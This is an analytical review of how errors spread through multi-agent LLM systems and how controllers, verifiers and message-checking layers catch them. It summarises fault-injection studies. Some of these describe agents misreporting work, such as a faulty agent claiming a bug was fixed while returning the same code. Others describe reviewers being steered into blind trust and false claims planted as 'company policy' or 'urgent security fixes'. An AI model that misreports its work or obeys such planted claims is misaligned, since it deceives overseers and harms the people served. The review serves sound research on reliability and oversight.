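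The most doubtful assumption is that errors start equally often at all five agents. A controller makes more decisions and reads more material than any worker, so it may well make more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues attributed 67.7 percent of failures to the controller in the systems they examined. If the same share of errors started there, the average spread would rise to about 71 percent in LangGraph and 73 percent in CrewAI. These figures are only a rough illustration, because a share of failures in other systems is not the same as a share of initial errors. None of these percentages is comparable with the error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

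The epidemic model predicts that the hub is the worst place for an error, but it greatly underestimates the difference. In a star with three workers, an error at the hub should contribute √3 (about 1.7) times as much to early growth as an error at a worker. The measured ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI. One explanation is that β differs by direction, because workers treat the controller's messages as assignments, while the controller assesses the workers' results and forwards only some of them.

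This is the same bottleneck that kept the rule about manufacturers' coupons from reaching the developer agent. A controller that passes on few findings will pass on few false ones, but the experiment doesn't show that it can tell false findings from true ones. An error can also make the result wrong without spreading to other workers. If the developer agent makes a wrong change and the controller approves it, customers will pay the wrong total.

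#### One recipient or all of them

Yu and colleagues measured how false information affects a workflow's final answers. They gave it either to one agent or, by putting it in the shared input, to every agent that received that input. They tested three Qwen models on HotPotQA questions in six kinds of workflow, including a sequence, a hierarchy, a debate and a mesh. Averaged over the workflows, accuracy fell by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the false information and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the shared input.

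The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained false information. A workflow's accuracy without errors also didn't predict how much accuracy it would lose. With one of the smaller models, the mesh fell from 38 percent correct answers to 8 percent when the shared input was false, while a workflow with rounds of feedback fell only from 34 to 28 percent.

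These results suggest why a controller's error matters so much. If the customer's explanation is wrong and the controller copies it into every assignment, every agent receives the mistake. Yu and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they supplied the false information themselves instead of having a controller distribute it.

### Late corrections

An error becomes harder to undo once other work depends on it. In the checkout repair, a correction made soon after triage would change only the diagnosis. Two or three handoffs later, there may also be a lower tax rate in the settings, a test that expects it and a reply telling the customer that the old rate was wrong. A worker that receives a correction at that point will also have several documents that contradict the correction and agree with one another.

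Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. They measured it by counting the rounds of work that contained the error before someone intervened:

| Time of the correction | Agent corrected | Rounds with the error before it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| Step 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| Step 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The counts show that late corrections leave more work to redo, but not that agents resist them, because the researchers counted what happened before each correction and not whether it succeeded. A longer wait gives an error more rounds to appear, so some increase in the counts is almost inevitable. To test for resistance, researchers would need to send the same correction to the same agent at different times and count how many agents gave up the false claim.

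The damage from a late correction also depends on what the agents have done outside the conversation. They can rewrite a diagnosis, but if a customer has already paid a wrong charge, they can only reverse it with a refund. So whether a correction comes before the agents' output is released matters more than whether it comes at step 4 or step 6. Xie and colleagues built a message-checking layer to catch false claims earlier.

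### From links to routing designs

The six frameworks differ in more than how their agents are linked, so applying the results to routing designs takes some care. In LangGraph and CrewAI, the hub is also the controller, so the hub experiment shows that a controller's error spreads widely, but not how much of that spread comes from the hub's position and how much from its authority over the workers. A hub that only relayed messages might spread fewer errors, because workers would have less reason to treat its messages as orders.

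In a role chain, an error in triage can reach every later role, while an error in release reaches no other role. If every handoff passed errors on, and an error was equally likely to start at any of five roles, it would affect three of the five agents on average, counting the one where it started. But every error would reach the last agent, which produces the final result, so counting affected agents can make a chain look safer than it is.

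Chen and colleagues found that an early error affected more stages in longer chains. They planted an error near the start of an arithmetic task and counted the later stages with wrong values. Excluding tool failures, which didn't spread, the average rose from 0.9 with three stages to 4.7 with seven. However, much of the increase follows from the task's design, because a single language model carried out all the stages and each stage used the previous stage's number.

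Older results also suggest that chains are the most fragile arrangement. When Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, accuracy fell by 23.7 percentage points in chains, 10.5 in flat systems and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the chains, the faulty agent was sometimes the only one assigned to its task.

The experiments provide much less evidence about rule-based routers. LangChain's agents ran in a fixed order, which is the simplest possible rule, and the error reached most of the team. But none of the six frameworks used written conditions to choose between agents. Code that does this can't adopt a false claim as a controller can, and it doesn't rewrite the claim in a more confident tone, but it can copy a message unchanged to every agent on its list.

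A false claim can also make a rule choose the wrong route, as when the words "tax rate" send a report straight to the agent that edits the shop's settings. The claim then reaches fewer agents but still causes harm. The epidemic model doesn't cover this, because it keeps the links in *A* fixed throughout the run, whereas a conditional router changes which agents read which messages. Chen and colleagues' test of misleading flags measured how often a keyword router chose the wrong route, but not what happened to the error afterwards.

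Researchers could test whether rules contain errors better than a controller by replacing LangGraph's supervisor with a program that forwards the same messages, planting the same error in a worker and comparing the spread. If the spread rose sharply from 9.7 percent, the supervisor's judgement would have been limiting it, but if it stayed low, the restricted links would be enough to contain the error.

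### Controllers that stop and controllers that are wrong

A central controller, often called a single point of failure, can fail by stopping or by making wrong decisions. If it stops, the workers receive no further assignments and the repair halts. The shop still overcharges the customer, but nobody has changed the live code, and a simple time limit will reveal the problem. If the controller makes wrong decisions, the workers keep receiving and completing assignments, so someone who monitors only whether tasks finish will think the system is healthy.

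In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents built with AutoGen, in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They called a failure silent if the system carried on with no immediate sign of trouble but failed later.

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Worker's evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Request to a worker never arrives | 2.3% |
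| Old message arrives in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| Content is wrong | 26.3% |
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |

An incomplete message can be harder to notice than a missing one, which usually stops something. In one run, a verifier agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. With a more lenient definition of success, the last figure in the table might be lower.

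Zhou and colleagues also compared three workflows. With faults, a sequence of agents completed 3.3 percent of tasks, and a supervisor with a worker completed 3.2 percent. The third workflow, which they call flat, completed 53.0 percent. It was the same sequence of agents, except that the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent that made the final decision. This second copy raised success by about 66 percentage points when the evidence on the main path was lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had sent its evidence.

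About 52 percent of the flat workflow's remaining failures were silent, compared with 18 percent under the supervisor. The extra copy had removed many of the visible failures, but the number of silent ones stayed about the same. A standby controller would probably have the same limitation. It could take over when the main controller stops, but if it read the same task ledger, which listed the customer's explanation as a fact, it would give the same wrong assignments.

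*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests. One part uses faults that a program can detect, such as timeouts and malformed outputs. Another part replaces correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones that raise no ordinary error.

Chen and colleagues found that a model often recovered from a failed tool but never from a wrong value in its context. When a tool failed in their arithmetic task, the model always did the calculation by hand and got the right result. When the same calculation was presented as a loan approval, it recovered from the tool failure 70 percent of the time. Retrying didn't correct a wrong value in either version, because the value was still in the context.

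The same applies to restarting a controller. If it has only stopped, a restart may be enough for it to continue the checkout repair. If it has wrongly recorded that the tax rate is too high, someone must first correct that entry and look for copies in the workers' assignments, the code and the tests.

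## Catching and repairing errors before they spread

A check at a handoff can stop an error before the next agent builds on it. All three routing designs allow such checks, but they differ in where the checks happen and what evidence is available for them.

### Where a check can sit

With fixed rules, a programmer can require a check to pass before work moves from one agent to the next. In the checkout repair, the change could go to the release agent only after code has run two orders and got totals of 88 and 110 dollars. An agent's arguments can't affect the result, but the check covers only the orders that the programmer thought of.

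A central controller can compare the workers' results with each other and with the customer's report before combining them, so it may detect a contradiction that no programmer foresaw. But it often receives only summaries. If the developer agent reports "fixed, all tests pass", the controller can't tell which tests ran without requesting the test log.

An agent in a tester role can produce new evidence by running the changed code. Its instructions and the documents it receives determine what it tests, so if the work order contains a wrong total, the agent can end up testing for that total.

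| Design | Place of the check | Evidence | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A condition on a link | Fields and test results that code can read | A wrong total on an order that no test covers |
| Central controller | A review before it combines results | The request and the workers' reports | A false report that all tests passed |
| Predefined roles | A separate tester or reviewer | Whatever its inputs and tools provide | A wrong requirement in the work order |

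A team can combine these checks, for example with a rule that stops the controller from starting a release until the tester's log exists.

Ordinary code is good at catching faults that have a recognisable form. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three agent systems. Three of these types affected only how messages were delivered, by duplicating them, returning them to their sender or sending them to unrelated agents. MetaGPT's code filtered out such messages, and the system still completed more than 93 percent of the tasks it could complete without faults. The same filter would not catch a wrong diagnosis sent once to the right agent in the right format.

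### How much a controller's review can help

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple formula for the effect of a controller's review. Each of *n* workers makes an error with probability *p*, and the controller catches each error with probability *d*. The whole result fails if at least one error gets through:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

*p*(1 − *d*) is the chance that a given worker makes an error and the controller misses it. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that no error gets through from that worker, and raising the result to the power *n* gives the chance that none gets through from any worker.

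Suppose four workers each have an error rate of 10 percent. Without review, the result fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If the controller catches 60 percent of errors, the chance of an uncaught error from each worker drops to 4 percent, and the result fails with probability 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent.

The formula assumes that the controller makes no mistakes of its own. In practice, it might misread a correct result or spoil it while writing the combined answer. If it ruins the result with probability *e*, independently of the workers' errors, the formula becomes

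P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

| Four workers, each with a 10% error rate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| No controller | 34% |
| Controller catches 60% of errors and makes none | 15% |
| Controller catches 60% and fails 5% of the time | 19% |
| Controller catches 60% and fails 23% of the time | 34% |

The benefit therefore vanishes when the controller's own error rate reaches about 23 percent. With a single worker, the threshold is about 6 percent, because there are fewer errors to catch but the controller can still ruin the result. A controller with a low error rate can be useful without being a good reviewer. With four workers, a controller that fails 5 percent of the time makes up for its own failures by catching just 12 percent of the workers' errors.

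These figures rest on generous assumptions. The formula assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that the controller has the same catch rate for every subtask, and that every caught error is repaired correctly. It also leaves out false alarms, where the controller sends back good work and causes delays.

### Copies of one model share blind spots

The workers and the controller often run on the same model, so an explanation that misled the triage agent may also mislead the controller. The controller is therefore most likely to miss the errors that its workers tend to make.

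Banu describes this with a correlation, ρ, between a worker's errors and a checker's misses. If *m* is the chance that the checker would miss an error on a typical task, then

P(error gets through) = *pm* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*))

With *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.4, the probability is 4 percent when ρ is 0, as in the example above. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 6.9 percent. With four workers and a controller that makes no errors of its own, this increases the chance of failure from 15 to 25 percent. At a correlation of about 0.41, the highest possible with these numbers, every error gets through.

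A controller that catches 60 percent of the errors people planted may catch far fewer of the errors its workers make by themselves. A team could easily overlook this difference when measuring its controller. The first formula needs the catch rate for the workers' own errors.

Using different models for the worker and the checker may help, but their errors may not be independent. Banu cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that, in ordinary software, independently developed programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. A test that runs the code is a better safeguard because its failures depend less on what a language model rates as plausible.

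Workers can also share blind spots with each other. In the extreme case, all four make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one makes an error is then only 10 percent instead of 34, but the controller can no longer detect the error by comparing their answers, because they all agree.

### Approval without real checking

The most common way to organise a check by an agent is a generator-verifier loop. Anthropic describes it as follows:

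1. A generator produces a first version of the work.
2. A verifier compares it with the required criteria.
3. If the work passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the verifier returns it with feedback on what is wrong.
4. The generator revises the work, and the verifier checks it again.
5. After a maximum number of rounds, the program hands the work to a person or returns the best attempt with a warning.

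Without the limit, a generator that can't fix the problem would keep sending drafts to the verifier. The loop also works poorly if judging the work is as hard as producing it, as it may be with a creative proposal.

Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the work is good will approve it. In the checkout repair, "review the change" is such an instruction. A better one is "Run the customer's order and the same order without a discount code, and report both totals", because it sets a specific task that the verifier can fail to do and produces totals that other agents can inspect.

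A reviewer that only reads may believe a description of the work over the work itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reviewing agent noticed a bug in some code and asked for a correction. The faulty agent returned the same wrong line with a comment saying the bug was fixed, and the reviewer approved it. The trick worked on all six systems in their study, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models may read code more carefully, but a reviewer that runs the code doesn't have to trust the comment.

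Even a good reviewer agent can stop checking if its instructions tell it to. Jia and colleagues tested this in Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer, a judge looks for errors, and other agents criticise and refine the answer if the judge finds any. The researchers told the judge to trust the first agent unconditionally and put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6.3 percent of the successes it had without these changes. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it kept 70.6 percent, because the judge often checked despite the instruction.

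This is a poor reason to choose a weaker model as a reviewer, since the same failure to follow instructions could make it skip a required check. The result better supports protecting the reviewer's instructions from changes and having code confirm that the review took place. A release rule that requires a test log would still work if someone told the tester agent to trust the developer agent.

### Which faults agents repair by themselves

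Chen and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into their arithmetic task, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carrying out every stage, then repeated the test with the loan-approval version. Each figure below comes from 30 runs.

| Fault | Correct final result, plain arithmetic | Correct final result, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains a wrong value | 0% | 0% |
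| Earlier outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

A tool failure is obvious. When an assignment was ambiguous, the model sometimes guessed the intended operation. In the last three faults, it received a plausible number and no clear sign of an error. The rise from 30 to 40 percent for ambiguous assignments is too small to show that the business setting helped, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30 percent figure runs from 13 to 47 percent.

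Two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, showed almost the same pattern on the arithmetic task. Both recovered from every tool failure, but neither recovered from the last three faults, except that Opus did so in 10 percent of cases with conflicting outputs. Retrying left the bad information in place and only delayed detection of the error.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked the model to look for and correct anomalies. With this request alone, it recovered from 8 percent of the hidden and ambiguous faults, about as many as without the request. When they also gave it the correct value from the previous stage, so that it had something reliable to compare its input with, it recovered from 67 percent.

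The trusted value also limited the damage in longer chains, where an early error usually spoils more of the later stages. With seven stages, it reduced the average number of spoiled stages from 4.6 to 0.83. The researchers used a controlled arithmetic chain and did not compare topologies. The results are therefore evidence about which faults a model notices, but they don't show whether a star or a mesh would contain those faults better.

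#### Three systems under the same faults

Jia and colleagues compared whole systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They scored each system by the share of tasks it still completes under a fault, out of those it completes without one. The ranges below cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
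| An instruction to trust other agents blindly | 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | 17–41% |

MetaGPT's agents work in sequence, so a bad plan goes straight to the agents that carry it out. Table-Critic can send work back for correction, and Jia and colleagues conclude that this loop neutralises over 40 percent of the faults that cause a linear workflow to fail.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the loop. MetaGPT wrote programs, while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and a fault that ruins a program may do less harm to a short answer. The two systems also differ in their roles, prompts and number of agents. A fairer test would add a feedback link to MetaGPT and inject the same faults into the same programming tasks.

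CAMEL, the third system, had to buy products in a simulated online shop. It kept 61 to 70 percent of its successes when an agent had conflicting roles, but none when agents had to trust each other blindly. When the researchers removed important information from messages, CAMEL kept about 67 percent of its successes and MetaGPT kept more than 90 percent. MetaGPT's agents worked in sequence, but later agents could recover the missing information from the shared pool of documents.

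Even the system with a loop struggled with contradictory and vague requests, probably because the judge worked from the same bad request as the other agents. Some agents recognised that their instructions conflicted but had no way to ask the user about it. Giving them a way to ask would be more useful than adding another reviewer.

### A second answer or an extra inspector

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2024, one faulty agent did the most harm in linear teams and the least in hierarchical ones. Across all teams, performance fell most in programming (22.6 percentage points) and least in translation (4.7 points), where a small mistake rarely ruins the whole answer.

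The researchers then tried two remedies. The "Challenger" adds text to every agent's instructions that allows the agent to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects errors. They tested both on Self-collaboration, the linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, using short programming problems. In some runs they rewrote the coder's instructions so that the coder would make subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors directly into the coder's messages.

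| Remedy | Problems solved, faulty instructions | Problems solved, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Without any faults, the team solved 76.2 percent. The two remedies together therefore recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 percentage points lost to faulty instructions, or 96.4 percent, which is the best result the researchers report.

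The problems were short enough for an inspector to solve almost from scratch, and the inspector was never faulty. In a large codebase, checking a change may require files that the inspector hasn't seen. An inspector that can rewrite every message could also introduce errors, although when there were no faults, the team did no worse with an inspector than without one.

Some planted errors improved the results. In one CAMEL conversation, the researchers inserted an obvious error below an existing bug. The other agent asked for a correction, and the faulty agent fixed both. An obvious mistake can prompt agents to recheck work when a subtle one doesn't, which is another reason tests with planted errors may overstate how well a team catches its own mistakes.

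When Zhou and colleagues disturbed messages, they found almost the opposite ranking, with the flat workflow far ahead of the supervisor. The two studies are compatible, because in both, the better results came from systems whose final agent had a second source, whether the structure was hierarchical or flat. In MAD, one of the hierarchical teams that Huang and colleagues tested, a judge saw answers from two debaters. In the newer study, the supervisor received evidence from one worker over one link, while the flat workflow delivered a second copy to the final agent.

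### Checking every message

Most of the checks so far look at a finished piece of work. The layer that Xie and colleagues built sits between the agents and checks individual claims in every message, without changing who can talk to whom:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them passes, and one that contradicts them fails.
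3. A setting determines what happens to the uncertain claims. "Speed" passes them on with a label, "balanced" verifies those from influential agents such as a controller, and "strict" verifies them all, using a knowledge base and a language model.
4. If any claim fails, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claims that still fail and sends the rest.

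For the checkout bug, the customer's claim that the tax rate is too high would start as uncertain. Under the strict setting, the system could look up the correct rate and block the claim. Under the speed setting, it would deliver the claim to the developer agent with a label, and the agent could still act on it.

The researchers tested the layer with planted false claims, some presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They ran the tests on one chain (MetaGPT), one star (LangGraph) and one mesh (AutoGen). For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them.

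| Method | Runs whose final result avoided the false claim | Runs that also gave a usable result | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The layer kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs on average, but on LangGraph the speed setting did so only 58 percent of the time when claims resembled company policy. Strict checking used 2.7 times as many tokens as the speed setting for an average gain of five percentage points, so it makes most sense where a single error would do serious harm.

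Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3.1 percent of final results avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent without any protection. This version still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

Guardrails can also block too much. AGrail, which judges whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79 percent of final results, but only 11 percent of runs gave a usable result without it. The new layer rejected individual claims and asked for a rewrite, which usually let the work continue.

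These tests measured whether a planted claim survived, so a final result could leave out that claim and still be wrong for another reason. The researchers also built the knowledge base for the experiment. A company whose records don't contain the relevant fact should expect a lower catch rate.

### Repair needs a clean source

After detecting an error, the system still has to find the right information. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires and fetches that evidence again if it doesn't.

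Of 106 failures, the first method repaired 68 percent and the second repaired the other 32 percent, with no overlap. Resending works when a message never arrived, but it repeats the fault when the message arrived with wrong or missing content, as retrying did in the arithmetic chain.

On tasks from a simulated discussion site, fetching the evidence again raised the success rate from 33 to 78 percent when the content of messages was wrong and from 44 to 78 percent when part of it was missing. The workflow also succeeded 78 percent of the time without any faults, so fetching the evidence again fully restored the success rate.

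That recovery depended on an undamaged route to the evidence. The researchers tested this with 18 runs in each condition:

| What the fault damaged | Sequence with protection | Flat workflow with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff only | 18 of 18 succeeded | 18 of 18 succeeded |
| The first handoff and later attempts to repair it | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

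The flat workflow kept working longer because it had a second route, but a good final result could hide earlier errors. In another test, it completed every task despite the faults, yet in 97 percent of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence at an intermediate step. Removing the second route later to save money could let those errors reach the final answer.

When the system fetched evidence again only after a failed check, it made 13 to 15 percent fewer web requests in fault-free runs than when it always fetched a second copy. Its success rate did not fall.

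An agent also can look again only while it still has access to the source. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a page of results while the worker was still browsing. The worker later received another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the researchers removed the evidence after browsing had ended, none of the 110 runs succeeded. A controller that starts a short-lived tester agent should therefore check the test log before that agent exits, while the agent can still run the missing order.

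## Measured comparisons of success, cost and error

Checks, controllers and extra agents all take up model calls that a single agent could have used on the task itself. A team is therefore worth running only if it does better than one agent given a similar number of calls.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which appeared in December 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, compares a single agent with four kinds of team on this basis. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a design and one of six benchmarks. Every design had the same task prompts and tools. The four teams work as follows:

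- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a last step combines their answers.
- **Centralised:** a controller directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a controller directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since superseded.

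| Benchmark | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Relative change with central control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% | −19.2% |
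| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | −50.3% |

Centralised teams scored 28.2 percentage points higher than single agents on financial analysis and 28.6 points lower on planning. Averaged over all six benchmarks, centralised teams solved 46.3 percent of tasks and single agents 46.6 percent.

The financial questions split easily into parts. One worker can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The controller then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, which uses the crafting rules of the game Minecraft, each action changes the materials available for the next. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The controller assigned separate workers to research the recipe and check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

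Most of the gain on financial analysis came from having several agents rather than a controller. Independent agents did about 57 percent better than a single agent, reaching near 55 percent success. Central control added roughly 8 points, putting it only 2 points ahead of debate. But on planning, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent.

The loss on Terminal-Bench is less certain. Each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design, so the 95 percent confidence interval for one model typically extends about 20 percentage points either way. The nine models together solved 12 fewer tasks out of 180 with a controller than without one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 7 of those. GPT-5 solved 3 more with a controller.

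The study varied the topology of its agent teams. None of the teams used written conditions to choose the next agent, and the study did not compare different sets of predefined roles, so its results can't be used to rank the three routing designs.

### What coordination costs

Teams took many more turns than a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response:

| Design | Success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Successes per token, relative to one agent |
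|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 |

The centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams each sent about 11 messages per task, so the hybrid team's extra turns didn't come from sending more messages.

The researchers say they matched total reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per attempt. That would leave a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a centralised team about 170, which could explain why teams struggled with planning. But the last column of the table suggests the totals weren't equal. If a centralised team succeeds as often as a single agent but has a third of the successes per token, it must use about three times as many tokens. A single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while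 three workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Perhaps the matching covered only some of the tokens. The centralised teams probably had the larger budget, which makes their average result look worse.

A cheaper controller may avoid some of this cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies. For all three, teams scored 2 to 5 points higher with the weak model as controller and the strong one as workers than with the roles reversed. These are small differences on 100 tasks, but they suggest that the best model isn't necessarily best used as the controller. They also fit poorly with Zhu and colleagues' finding that controllers were at fault in most failures.

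### How well the results predict a good design

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and measures of coordination. It explains 37 percent of the variation among configurations not used to fit it, or 41 percent with a different measure of ability. The coordination measures add very little, since a simpler equation with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36 percent.

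The equation picked the best design for 87 percent of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. It was less successful with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For web browsing, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three, but the hybrid team was best with none.

The study gives only weak evidence for its conclusion that tasks with many tools suffer most from coordination. The conclusion is plausible, because splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent fewer tokens for working out how to use the tools. But it rests on a coefficient of −0.096 for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, where efficiency means success divided by the relative number of turns. A single agent has the highest efficiency, so a negative coefficient implies that its advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows, which is the opposite of the conclusion.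 The coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for configurations sharing a benchmark (*p* = 0.205). In the raw results, central control lost only 1.2 percent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, but 19.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

The study also reports that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The researchers call this their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor of team success under stricter tests. But that shows only that teams also do better on easier tasks. The term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents doesn't pass the same test (*p* = 0.105). The 45 percent threshold is also a poor guide to whether a team needs a controller, since single agents scored below it on web browsing and terminal tasks, where central control brought no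 gain.

### Two measures of error

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 under central control. The researchers estimated one factor for each design from the text of the traces and used it for every benchmark.

These factors, including the 17.2, can't be ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. The study also defines a whole-task measure, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The average success rates in the table above give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.03 for hybrid teams, 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised ones.

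The factor of 17.2 can't measure how errors spread from agent to agent either, because independent agents never exchange messages. The researchers attribute it to mistakes that reach the combined answer unchecked. They also counted factual errors, and teams with a controller or a debate made 22.7 percent fewer of them than a single agent. A factor of 4.4 would suggest many more errors, so the two measures must count different things. In the fitted equation, the trace factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

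The lower trace factor for centralised teams is compatible with the experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which an error planted in the hub reached every agent. The factor covers errors wherever they start, while the experiment tested an error that started at the controller. A controller can stop a worker's mistake because it reads the worker's report before passing anything on, but no agent in a star has the same chance to stop the controller's own mistake.

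### A manager or a shared forum

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on longer tasks with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent had 12 hours to improve a solution and could call an automatic scorer at any time. A flat team had ten agents that shared a forum, with no roles and no manager. In an orchestrated team, one of the ten agents assigned work to the other nine, which could not communicate with each other.

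On three tasks, orchestrated teams scored lower than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On a groundwater problem, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4 out of 100, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Wang and colleagues explain that workers had to wait for the controller and could share findings only through it.

Replacing the forum with a controller also removed most of the links between agents, so the experiment changed two things at once. Testing a team with both a forum and a controller would show which change made the results worse.

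Independent agents also had an advantage here because the automatic scorer could pick the best of ten complete attempts, so nine bad answers did no harm. In the previous study, a final step had to combine the answers without any information about which was right. The checkout repair is between these two cases, since tests can reject many wrong fixes but not all of them.

### Free teams, assigned roles and a chief executive

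Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to comparing routing designs. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried three prompts:

- The free prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
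- The role prompt specified the types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The hierarchy prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games that ran at a speed unsuitable for people and had interfaces that were very hard to understand.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference to how the agents worked. Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, the agents merged into the main program, and how much they shared code, meaning that they contributed mostly to files others wrote. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files.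 Only Sonnet 5 merged often and also shared a lot of code.

This is weak evidence that roles and hierarchy don't matter. When every game is bad, the benefits of better organisation are hard to detect. The prompts also changed only the agents' instructions. Under a chief executive, every agent could still write on the forum and propose changes without an assignment. A controller with sole permission to start work might have had more effect. Anthropic's published figures for merging and sharing average the three prompts together, so they don't show whether the chief executive reduced conflicts.

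A separate experiment in the same report compares work that people divided in advance with work that agents divided themselves. Independent agents searched assigned parts of 15 software projects for security flaws, while 45 agents with a shared forum chose where to look. With Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (about 3 per million), and the cooperating agents found 266 using 27 million (about 10 per million). But roughly half of the 266 were outside the parts assigned to the independent agents. Within those parts, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company might find more by using both.

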